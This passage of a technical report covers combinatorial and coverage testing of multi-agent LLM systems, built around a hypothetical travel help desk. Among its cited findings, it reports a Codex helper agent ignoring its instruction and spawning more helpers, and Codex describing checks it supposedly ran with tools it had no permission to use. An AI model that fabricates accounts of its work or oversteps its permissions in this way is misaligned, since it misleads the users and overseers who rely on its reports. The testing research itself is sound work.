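| 15 | D | C | 3 | look-up | 2 | fixed order | off | on |
| 16 | D | D | 2 | refunds | 3 | as tool | on | on |

Configuration 13 is needed only to pair coordinator D with specialist A. The other 15 configurations cover every other pair, so the company can use its most popular values for the remaining settings in configuration 13, as long as the refund tools come with approval.

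At a thousand two-minute runs per configuration, as before, one configuration takes about 33 hours of machine time. All 16 take about three weeks, compared with nearly 20 years for the full 5,184. A three-way array needs at least 48 configurations, and possibly more, so it would take more than two months.

The array's 16 configurations cover at most 896 of the 1,457 triples, or 61%, because each configuration contains only 56. For example, coordinator B and specialist C appear together only in configuration 7, which has the booking tools, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when that pair of models can issue refunds. Whether such failures are common enough to justify a three-way array depends on how many settings a typical failure involves.

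A short array also has little redundancy. Each model pair occurs in only one configuration. If that configuration fails at the first step of every conversation, its other pairs count as covered even though the tests hardly reached them. When a configuration fails, any of its 28 pairs could have caused the failure. The tester can rule out pairs that also occur in working configurations, then change one setting at a time in the failing configuration.

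### What makes an array longer

The lower limit depends much more on the settings with the most values than on the number of settings. If the company added a fifth model to both model settings, a pairwise array would need at least 25 configurations and a three-way array at least 75. Adding another on/off setting would not change either limit.

The extra specialist from earlier quadruples the number of configurations, but the lower limit for pairs stays at 16 and the limit for triples rises only from 48 to 64, because three settings now have four values each. This slow growth is the main reason to use covering arrays for products that keep gaining options. It is also a reason not to merge settings to keep the list short, since an extra setting with few values adds few configurations to test.

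Arrays from greedy tools can be shortened slightly. Yang and colleagues ran two common tools, PICT and Jenny, on 100 randomly generated systems and found that the tools used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of pairs. Their method, SeqTG, keeps most of PICT's tests and uses an exact optimisation program to choose the rest. When it kept 90%, the arrays were 1.5% shorter on average and took a median of 35 seconds to compute. When it kept 80%, they were 2.9% shorter, but the median time rose to about an hour and a half.

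On 47 small and medium-sized configurable systems, Krupke and colleagues' algorithm found shorter pairwise arrays than earlier methods in 85% of cases, and in 63% it used their lower limits to prove that no shorter array exists. Each configuration the travel company can drop saves 33 hours, so even a saving of 2% or 3% matters to it, though it would hardly matter if a test took a second. The 40% figure may be more useful to a company that can't run a full array, as it suggests that a list just over half as long would still cover around 90% of the pairs.

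### Measuring tests that nobody designed as an array

Most companies already have tests, and t-way coverage can be measured for those too. The tester lists the settings used in a table, with one row for each test and one column for each setting, then checks every two columns to see which pairs of values occur. Pairwise coverage is the number of distinct pairs found divided by the number of pairs allowed. The tester can calculate this without access to the program's code and before running anything.

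There are two ways to count, and they can give very different results. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with four tests of four on/off settings:

| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 24 pairs of values, 19 occur, so coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs of columns, b with d and c with d, contain all four of their combinations, so the stricter measure that Kuhn and colleagues call simple t-way coverage is 33%. The travel company's plan of changing one setting at a time covers 56% of pairs of values, but its simple t-way coverage is zero because it doesn't cover every combination for any of the 28 pairs of settings.

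Kuhn and colleagues developed these measures for spacecraft software with 82 variables, most of them on/off and none with more than six values. Engineers had written over 7,000 tests for it, covering normal operation and many kinds of fault, without aiming for combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016), a page from the US standards institute, lists the results for this system and others whose tests came from conventional methods:

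| Tests for | Two-way | Three-way | Four-way | Five-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.697 |
| Spacecraft control | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Train control | 0.830 | 0.550 | 0.320 | 0.180 |
| JFreeChart, a charting library | 0.577 | 0.250 | not listed | not listed |
| Data analytics, the lowest of six | 0.120 | 0.010 | not listed | not listed |

The spacecraft tests covered 94% of pairs, which is good for tests written for another purpose. But thousands of carefully written tests still missed more than 800 pairs, even though the lower limit for a pairwise array here is only 36 tests, because two variables have six values each. More tests of the same kind tend to repeat combinations already tested, so it is usually less work to list the missing pairs and add a few tests that contain them.

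The travel company could apply the same count to its past test runs, using the settings read back from the running system. It might find, for example, that specialist D has never run with memory on.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined how well different measures of a test suite predict how many faults it detects. They generated more than 270,000 suites of up to 50 tests for eight open-source programs, including the file compressor gzip and the Linux kernel. They compared t-way coverage with other kinds of measures, such as how evenly the tests spread over all possible configurations.

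The share of value combinations covered was the best predictor overall, and it worked best for triples. Pairwise coverage soon gets close to 100%, after which good and better suites have nearly the same score. Four-way and higher coverage stays low for every suite because there are so many combinations. A weighted average over several sizes of combination did about as well as three-way coverage alone.

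On average, three-way coverage accounted for about 59% of the variation in faults detected (an R² of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but the results varied widely. Qin and colleagues tested each program with all its settings and with only some of them. R² was about 0.95 in one version of the search tool grep and 0.04 or less in one version of gzip.

The measure may be less useful in practice than the correlation suggests. A larger suite covers more triples and finds more faults, so some of the correlation probably reflects size alone. For three of the programs, a fault counted as detected if a test contained one of the value combinations recorded for it, so the definition of detection itself links it to coverage. All eight programs are also conventional software, where a test that fails once will normally fail again.

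The results support reporting three-way coverage for the travel company, even when the tests are designed to cover only pairs. Two arrays with 100% pairwise coverage can cover different numbers of triples, and the one that covers more is probably the better choice.

### Covering arrays and language models

A related design, the sequence covering array, is a list of orderings that together put any few items, usually three, in every possible relative order. Four items have 24 orderings, but six are enough to cover any three items: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. Items A, B and C, for instance, appear in these six as ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB.

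Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used these six orderings in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025) to test whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the order of the options. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, questions on eight subjects from MMLU, a common benchmark. A question failed if the model's answer to any of the six reordered versions differed from its answer to the original, whether or not the original answer was correct.

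| Subject | Questions | Correct in original order | Answer changed at least once | Changed in three or more of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 234 | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 198 | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 324 | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 311 | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 100 | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College computer science | 98 | 54% | 79% | 51% |
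| Algebra | 100 | 21% | 98% | 85% |

For four of the subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 alternative orderings. The six orderings had caught 78% of the order-sensitive questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and all of them in algebra. That is a good result for about a quarter of the tests, but the researchers did not compare them with six orderings picked at random, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the design.

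It also can't separate the effect of order from chance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. In algebra it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses will change its answer in almost any test of this kind. They conclude that arrays for language models may need to contain each combination more than once, though once is usually enough for ordinary software.

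The travel company could use the same six orderings if its coordinator had four tools and their order in the prompt might affect which one it calls.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of only two earlier uses of combinatorial testing on language models, one that swapped words for synonyms and one that varied medical prompts. *TestifAI* (2026) discusses covering arrays for combinations of disturbances to a model's input, but objects that the arrays ensure variety without predicting how the model will behave under several disturbances at once. All of this work varies the model's input but not the system around the model.

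Two studies come closer to varying configurations. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) considers how to choose a good combination of model, prompts and generation settings. Zine and colleagues used pairwise sampling to pick some of their text-generation configurations, but these contained no tools, roles or delegation.

The size of a covering array is calculated the same way for agent systems as for ordinary software. But we don't yet know how many of an agent system's failures a pairwise or three-way array would catch. No published study appears to have built an array that varies models, prompts, tools, roles and delegation patterns together, and then counted the failures it found.

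## Do failures in agent systems come from combinations of only a few settings?

A covering array is worth using only if most failures depend on a combination of just a few settings. In ordinary software, most failures depend on only one or two conditions, and researchers have recorded none that requires more than six. The evidence for agents is much more limited. It suggests that pairs of settings matter a great deal and that some triples do too, but most of it comes from average scores rather than from failures traced to their causes.

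### Failure reports from ordinary software

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA data system. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, add network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance system:

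| Failures that need at most | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 condition | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| 2 conditions | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 conditions | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 conditions | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 conditions | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
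| 6 conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers had inserted the collision-avoidance faults on purpose, so those faults may not be typical. In the other five systems, three or fewer conditions were enough to trigger at least 87% of failures. Training slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, add later data on the MySQL database, Apache and other programs, and still show no failure that needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations gives very strong assurance, though no guarantee.

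If the travel company's failures followed the web server's pattern and occurred every time their conditions coincided, a pairwise array would expose the 70% that need one or two conditions. Another 19% of failures would need three conditions. The company's 16 configurations contain at most 61% of the triples, so they would also expose some of these failures, up to 12% of the total.

Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions needed for the failure. A failure that needs seven conditions is also hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to appear in such a data set with a known cause. The counts for the browser and the server tend to be too high instead, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary.

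The conditions in these studies include inputs, such as the oven's timer, as well as settings. If a help-desk failure occurs only when memory is on, the refund tools are available and the request involves a flexible ticket, it has three conditions but only two settings. An array that covers every pair of settings can catch it, provided that one of the test requests involves a flexible ticket.

### Testing every variant of JHipster

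Failure reports include only the failures that someone noticed. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Test them all, is it worth it?* by testing all 26,256 valid configurations of JHipster, an open-source program that generates web applications from choices such as the database and the login method. Two people needed four months to build the test system, and 80 machines then ran it for four nights.

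In total, 9,376 configurations (36%) failed to compile or build. Six faults caused nearly all of these failures. Five of them occurred only when two features were combined. For example, the MariaDB database did not work with the build tool Gradle, which broke 13% of all configurations. The sixth required four features: MariaDB, an application built as a single unit, no search engine and the packaging tool Docker.

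JHipster's developers were already testing 12 configurations after every change. They had chosen these mainly for their popularity with users, and all 12 worked. Halin and colleagues then compared other ways to choose a sample:

| Sample | Configurations | Faults found, out of six | Average for a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' selection | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Every feature at least once | 8 | 2 | 2.2 |
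| Every pair | 41 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Every combination of four | 374 | 6 | 5.6 |

Samples that turned on one feature at a time used 34 configurations and found 3.1 faults on average, while samples that turned off one feature at a time found 2.4. Both found fewer faults than random samples of the same size, which is another reason not to test by changing a default configuration one setting at a time.

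Random samples did nearly as well as the arrays because the number of features behind a fault doesn't reliably predict how rare it is. The four-feature fault affected 5.6% of all configurations, so a random sample of 41 would include at least one affected configuration about 90% of the time. A two-feature fault, caused by combining the MongoDB database with social login, affected only 128 configurations, or 0.5%. A random sample of the same size would include one of these only 18% of the time, while a pairwise array always does, so the array's advantage is largest for rare pairs.

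Failures in JHipster were easy to detect and diagnose because a web application either builds or doesn't, and an error message usually points to the cause. Failures in a help desk run by agents can be harder to notice because the replies may still be polite and the problem may affect only some customers.

### Why agents may not follow the same pattern

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the counts are so low because most branches, the points where a program makes decisions, test few variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable, 94% on at most two and 98% on at most three. Faulty code behind a branch runs only when the branch's conditions hold, so most failures should need few conditions too. In most of the systems, failures needed somewhat more conditions than the branches did, perhaps because earlier testing had removed the faults that were easy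 to find.

This explanation fits the harness, which is ordinary code. The video program, for instance, looped because just two conditions coincided. But it doesn't fit the model, because a language model processes its instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation together. Any of them can affect any word it produces, and no branch limits how many settings can matter at once.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warned that combinatorial testing may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. An agent's conversation with a customer is such a sequence.

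Some evidence from machine learning is more encouraging. *TestifAI* uses tests with one or two disturbances, such as blur or a change in brightness, to predict how well a classifier copes with three or four at once. The overall prediction error was below 7% on five image and text tasks. However, a classifier answers in one step, unlike many agent systems, and the average error over many combinations can be low even when one combination fails badly.

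### All 32 combinations of five agent components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five components that developers commonly add to an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection (telling the model to check its progress after each step). Each component was a block of text in the agent's instructions. The experiment used a single agent, so it did not involve delegation.

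The main tests used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model. Smaller sets of tests used two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and others from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The HotpotQA score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

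Over ten repetitions on the 8B model, tool use alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177. Tool use alone scored higher in eight of the ten, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023).

Liu then tried to predict the 32 scores with a main-effects model, which gives each component a fixed effect and adds them up. If $S$ is the set of components that are switched on, the predicted score is

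$$\hat f(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}w_i.$$

This formula has only six numbers to estimate, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. When Liu left out one combination at a time and predicted its score from the rest, the figure was 87%. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components improved the fit to 94%, but the figure for left-out combinations dropped to 75% because the pair terms had mostly fitted noise.

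This result gives only limited support for judging each component separately. Tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the published scores. Part of that effect is an artifact of the design, because the tool-use block also contained the command for submitting an answer. Adding up the separate effects of the other four components explains only about 40% of the remaining variation. A formula with 16 numbers fitted to 32 data points was also likely to overfit, so its poor predictions are weak evidence that pairs of components don't matter.

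### A reversal that involves three settings

The effect of reflection depends on both tool use and the model:

| Components | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |

When tool use is on, adding reflection lowers the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raises the 70B model's score by the same amount. When tool use is off, reflection changes little for either model. Model, tool use and reflection therefore all interact. A pairwise array would test tool use with reflection at least once, but perhaps only on the 70B model, where the combination works well.

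The scores in the table come from single runs. Over ten repetitions on the 8B model, reflection lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193, a smaller loss than in the table but still unlikely to be chance. Liu did not repeat the 70B runs, so the gain on that model is less certain.

There is also tentative evidence of a three-way effect among the components themselves. On the 8B model, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If these losses added up, the agent with all three components would score 0.145, but it scored 0.271. Liu's estimate of the pure three-way effect, which also accounts for the scores without tools, is 0.175, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352. Liu calls this exploratory, and caution seems right. The agent with all three components beat the additive prediction by 0.126 in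 the single run but by only 0.045 in the ten-run averages, and the three-way effect was close to zero on the mathematics problems.

The kind of task also mattered. On the mathematics problems, the 8B model got 22% right with tool use alone, 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five components. A configuration that does well on one kind of request may therefore do poorly on another.

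These are all average scores, and an average over 100 questions can easily miss rare failures. A fault that affects one customer in 500 has an 82% chance of never appearing in 100 conversations. Liu also looked at 19 individual questions that the 8B model answered well with tool use alone but failed with all five components. In 17 of them, adding a single component to tool use was enough to spoil the answer, though which components did so varied by question. This is the closest the study comes to counting the settings behind a failure, and it suggests that failures on a given model come from pairs of settings.

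The gap between simple and fully equipped agents vanished on Claude Haiku 4.5, where all eight combinations Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Today's best models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5, so this kind of interference may no longer matter for them. But combinations with similar average scores can still fail on different questions.

### A prompt that made two models stop acting

A hardware-design benchmark provides a clearer example of a harmful pair of settings. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, 2026) tested seven open models that had 14 tools for creating electronic components, adding ports and connecting them. It ran each model with every combination of four system prompts, two levels of detail in the tool descriptions and two rules for keeping the conversation history. The main score is the share of required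 tool calls that the agent made correctly.

One of the prompts was few-shot, meaning it contained worked examples. For five models, the examples changed the average score by at most 0.04. But Gemma 4 31B dropped from 0.956 with its best other prompt to 0.571 with the few-shot prompt, and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B dropped from 0.731 to 0.179. Gemma 4 26B was among the five models whose scores changed little, which is another reason not to treat a vendor's models as one value.

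The two models stopped calling tools, so their rates of failed and unnecessary calls went down. A tester who looked only for wrong calls would have concluded that the examples helped.

A pairwise array includes every combination of model and prompt, so it would have exposed this failure, provided the test oracle detects missing actions. Changing one setting at a time could have missed it.

Shorter tool descriptions raised the rate of failed calls for every model, so testing that setting alone would have revealed the problem. Whether keeping the history of earlier tasks does harm depends on the model and the request. On self-contained tasks, keeping it hardly affected six of the models but cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.667 to 0.192. On tasks that referred back to earlier ones, Llama 3.1 8B's best overall configuration, which discards the history, scored only 0.113, while another configuration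 reached 0.538.

The benefit of using several agents also depended on the model. When Gemma 4 26B planned the work and Llama 3.1 8B carried it out, the average score rose from 0.554 to 0.718, though some of this gain probably came from the stronger planner. With Gemma 4 26B in both roles, splitting the work this way did not help on these tasks, but it raised the score from 0.858 to 0.950 in a longer session of 60 tasks.

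All seven models ran locally in compressed form, while the travel company would more likely rent a stronger model. The study is still a useful warning, because one capable model did little more than half of its work when given a prompt that is harmless for most models.

### Comparisons of whole architectures

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), varies how agents work together. It tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five architectures (a single agent and four kinds of team) and six benchmarks. It kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same within each benchmark.

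The best architecture depended on the task. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where each agent could research a different part of the question. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams of isolated agents scored 70% lower than single agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The teams divided these steps among several agents and spent much of their budget on messages.

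Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict the scores. With only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, it accounted for 36.0% of the variation in configurations left out of the fit. The full version, with nine interaction terms and several measures of coordination, reached 37.3%, so the interactions they chose added almost nothing. This doesn't show that settings act separately, because the formula has no term for whether a task can be divided into parallel parts, which is how the researchers explain the opposite results for finance and Minecraft.

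In a smaller experiment on a web-research benchmark, a weak Anthropic model coordinating strong ones scored 0.42, while a team of only strong Anthropic models scored 0.32. With OpenAI and Google models, mixing weak and strong ones under a coordinator lowered the score. A tester could not have predicted these results by rating each model separately, which supports testing all 16 of the travel company's pairs of coordinator and specialist models.

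### How many failures arise between agents?

Cemri and colleagues addressed a related question in 2025 with MAST, a taxonomy that sorts failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, and a language model did the large-scale labelling. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the taxonomy, gives the groups' shares as 44.2% for faults in the system's design, 32.3% for misalignment between agents and 23.5% for inadequate checking of the result.

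By that count, about a third of failures arise between agents. But this category includes going ahead without asking for clarification (6.8% of failures), which a single agent can also do. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which clearly require a second agent, together make up only 2.7% of failures.

Kim and colleagues used a narrower definition, which covers misread messages, conflicts over who does what and agents with different views of the current state. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in teams with a coordinator, 3.2% in teams of equals and 12.4% in teams that combined both structures. Coordinators also reduced failures to use information from earlier steps to 8.3%, from a baseline of between 15.8% and 25.2%.

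The choice of model can considerably change the mix of failures. *MASLab* (2025) reports that when one multi-agent method ran on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors that left no usable answer made up more than half of its failures on two of three benchmarks. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors.

These shares don't show how many settings must combine to cause a failure. Suppose the coordinator doesn't pass the booking number to the refund specialist. The cause might be prompt version 2 alone, or prompt version 2 combined with model B and a handoff. A taxonomy puts both cases under the same heading. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, allows several labels for one failure because its causes can interact, but those causes are not settings.

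*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to linking configuration to failures. In its case studies of forecasting agents, criticism between agents suppressed a correct minority view, while a fixed sequence of agents produced a confident forecast from evidence that no later agent had checked. The paper suggests that a tester could predict the likely type of failure from the configuration. The case studies cover only three forecasts, but they connect a single setting, the delegation pattern, with particular failures.

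### Pairs for every setting, triples for models, prompts and tools

For the travel company, the evidence supports covering every pair of settings as a minimum, plus every combination of the coordinator's model, its prompt and the tool set, since Liu's reversal involved a model, a block of instructions and the use of tools. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a free NIST tool, ACTS, that can cover triples for some settings and pairs for the rest. This mix would need at least 36 configurations, compared with 16 for pairs alone and 48 for all triples.

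The array should also include the type of request, because the task changed the effect of a setting in all three experiments. If the company treats request type as a ninth setting with up to four values, the lower limit for pairs stays at 16.

Nobody has shown whether agents have failures that occur only when four or more settings combine. Liu's 32 combinations could in principle reveal such failures, but most of the scores come from a single run, and even the three-way effect is barely distinguishable from noise. Ordinary software has had some failures of this kind, which is a reason to expect a few in agents.

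A study like the one on JHipster would answer much of this question. The travel company has 4,320 allowed configurations, about a sixth as many as JHipster. Running each one a thousand times, at two minutes per run, would take 80 machines 75 days. It would be harder to judge the 4.3 million conversations and then rerun the failed ones with one setting changed at a time to find out which settings each failure depended on.

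## What can be covered inside a single configuration?

Each row of the travel company's covering array fixes the models, prompts, tools and roles, but tests limited to baggage questions would still miss most of the product. Measuring coverage inside a configuration therefore requires a separate inventory of what to test. Researchers have built such inventories from the harness's code, the agents and permissions that developers declare, and lists of expected behaviour.

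### Code that handles the model's output

The harness is ordinary code, so statement and branch coverage work for it. The part most specific to agents is the code that depends on what a model returns, which Xiong and colleagues define precisely. Let $H$ be the statements in the harness and $S$ the statements that call a model, and let $s \to h$ mean that $h$ depends on $s$, directly or through other statements. The model-dependent code is then

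$$\{h\in H : s\to h \text{ for at least one } s\in S\}.$$

A statement depends on a model call if it uses a value that came from the model, or if such a value decides whether the statement runs. In the travel company's harness, this would include the code that reads the coordinator's choice of specialist and the code that holds a refund for approval, which runs only after a model outputs a refund request. Code that connects to the database at start-up would not depend on one.

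In the ten agent systems that Xiong and colleagues examined, this code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, so it contains more than its share of decisions. The developers' own tests ran 41.18% of these branches on average. The averages given earlier, 44.27% of lines run and 33.60% of inserted faults caught, hide large differences:

| System | Lines covered | Branches covered | Inserted faults caught |
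|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 41% | 34% |

OpenClaw's tests ran only 12 percentage points more of these lines than SWE-agent's, but caught more than twice as many faults. Across all ten systems, about 38% of the inserted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing. More coverage could help with the first group, but catching the second requires tests that check more.

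Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions in this code and checked whether the tests exercised every outcome of each one. The tests exercised all outcomes for 26% of the decisions and no outcomes for half. Coverage was lowest for orchestration decisions, which control how a run proceeds and which agent acts. Of the 98 orchestration decisions, the tests fully covered 14 and never reached 62. They fully covered 63 of 165 decisions about tool calls and 15 of 30 policy checks.

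The researchers suggest that tool calls are easier to test than orchestration decisions because they have a fixed format, so a tester can write valid examples and vary them. An orchestration decision often depends on everything that has happened in the run so far. This is a problem for the travel company, since orchestration is what distinguishes its product from a single chatbot. Consistent with this, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reviewed the code repositories of agent projects and found mostly conventional regression tests, with much less systematic testing of tool use over several steps.

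### What scripted replies can test

Getting a real model to send one particular reply can take many attempts, so developers often replace it with a mock, which has the same interface but returns replies the tester wrote in advance. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for a prototype agent that helps drivers. The mock greets the driver, asks for permission to examine the car, calls two tools and reports that everything is fine. The test then switches to the real model, has the driver ask for winter tyres, and checks in the log that the agent looked up free appointments and booked one.

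The travel company could use scripts to bring its system to any point in a conversation. A script can make the coordinator name a specialist that doesn't exist, request the same refund twice or leave out the booking number, so the tester can see whether the harness handles these errors. Such tests run almost instantly, incur no model fees and are easy to repeat.

However, a scripted reply doesn't show what the real model would do. A script could trigger the earlier handoff to the Spanish specialist on the first attempt, although the real model needed four. The handoff code would then count as covered, but the tester still wouldn't know which requests lead to it. It makes sense to record coverage from scripted replies separately from coverage from the real model.

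Kohl and colleagues add that a test that mocks every component reveals little about how the real ones work together, and that tests based on existing code can't detect missing features. Their own tests covered 96% of the driver agent's code, which has only 136 statements. This figure does not measure coverage of the prompt or the model. Their evidence that the method saves effort is qualitative.

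Scripts also contain only the replies that somebody thought of. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 255 bugs that appear only when a particular model reply meets harness code that mishandles it, found among 3,037 actively discussed issue reports (8.4%) for four agent projects. In one, the coding agent Codex created a helper agent and gave it a copy of the coordinator's conversation and an instruction to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the instruction, behaved like a second coordinator and created more helpers. A script in which the helper always follows the instruction would cover the same handoff code without revealing the problem.

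In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent produced a wrong result without any error message. One user found that Codex had described checks it had supposedly run with tools it had no permission to use. Only a comparison with the log of tool calls exposed this. Once someone reports such a reply, a tester can put it in a script, so runs with the real model can supply material for later scripted tests.

A script must also be realistic. Xiong and colleagues found that all ten systems used mocks extensively, but Kimi Code had reusable helpers for building valid replies and sequences of calls, while OpenClaw's developers had built theirs more or less case by case. The researchers then built HarnessTester, a tool that uses a language model to write tests for uncovered model-dependent code. It gives the model information about the data and call order that each part of the harness expects. In two hours per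 system, it raised line coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points.

HarnessTester exposed 43 of 250 past bugs that the developers' tests had missed. It was given the function or class that contained each bug, but no information about the bug itself, and still missed 83% of them. Without the information about the harness's expectations, it exposed 15. Two general-purpose test generators exposed only two bugs between them.

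HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in recent versions of the systems. Developers already knew about 34 of these and have confirmed 69 of the other 88. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of its actions, but it missed a secret in a list inside another list. To expose the bug, the test had to build a valid record with such a list and then inspect the saved file. With memory on, the travel company's notes about a customer could leak a card number in the same way.

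### Agents, permissions and delegations

Code coverage can't show which agents took part, because the same few lines may handle every handoff. If a test has run those lines for the booking specialist, a handoff to the refund specialist adds nothing to the figure. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count the structure that the developer has declared. They describe a system as a graph

$$G=(V_A,\,V_T,\,E_{\text{allow}},\,E_{\text{restrict}},\,E_{\text{del}}),$$

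where $V_A$ is the set of agents and $V_T$ the set of tools. The three sets of links record which tools an agent may use, which tools it must not use and which agents it may delegate to. Each of their four criteria applies the general coverage formula to one inventory. Their example is an airline help desk with a triage agent, an agent for frequently asked questions (FAQ) and a seat-booking agent:

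| Criterion | Coverage items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | triage; FAQ; seat booking | 3 |
| Allowed tools used | FAQ agent with the FAQ look-up; seat agent with the seat update | 2 |
| Restricted tools probed | triage agent with either tool; FAQ agent with the seat update; seat agent with the FAQ look-up | 4 |
| Delegations observed | triage to FAQ; FAQ to triage; triage to seat booking; seat booking to triage | 4 |

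The total is 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13. Two ordinary conversations can cover nine of these (69%), leaving only the restricted tools. In one, a customer asks about baggage, and the FAQ agent looks up the answer and hands the customer back to the triage agent. In the other, a customer changes seats and is also handed back to the triage agent.

But neither conversation includes a customer who asks about baggage and then wants a different seat. A fault might appear only at that second handoff, for example if the triage agent is still dealing with the first question. Testing this sequence would not increase measured coverage, because the criteria count only single steps.

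The inventory is also specific to one configuration. Suppose the travel company enables all three specialists, with handoffs in both directions. Every specialist may look up bookings, but only the booking specialist may change them and only the refund specialist may issue refunds. The inventory then has 22 items: four agents, five allowed tools, seven restricted tools and six delegations. With only the booking specialist enabled, it has 10. Full coverage of the smaller system provides no evidence about the 12 items that exist only in the larger one.

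To test the criteria, Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted the graphs of ten workflows built with OpenAI's agent software. A language model wrote a customer request for each item to be covered, without naming the agent or tool. If the log showed that the request had missed its target, the model was given the log and wrote another, for up to five attempts in total. Dummy tools recorded each call.

| Coverage item | Listed | Observed | Share |
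|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool used | 65 | 45 | 69% |
| Delegation followed | 41 | 31 | 76% |
| Restricted tool called | 248 | 23 | 9% |

Each result comes from a single run with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a repeat could give different results. The paper's abstract gives different figures for the table's first two rows, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. The table's figures are probably correct, because they match the results for the ten separate workflows and, together with the 49 agents, add up to the 403 items the abstract itself reports. With the abstract's figures, the total would be 420.

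Coverage depended heavily on how many handoffs it took to reach a tool from the start of the conversation. In four workflows where every tool was at most one handoff away, the tests used all seven allowed tools. In three workflows where a coordinator chose among several specialists, the tests used 19 of 23 tools, and most misses occurred because two specialists had overlapping jobs. The travel company is likely to see similar misses between its refunds and complaints specialists, since a customer angry about a late refund could go to either.

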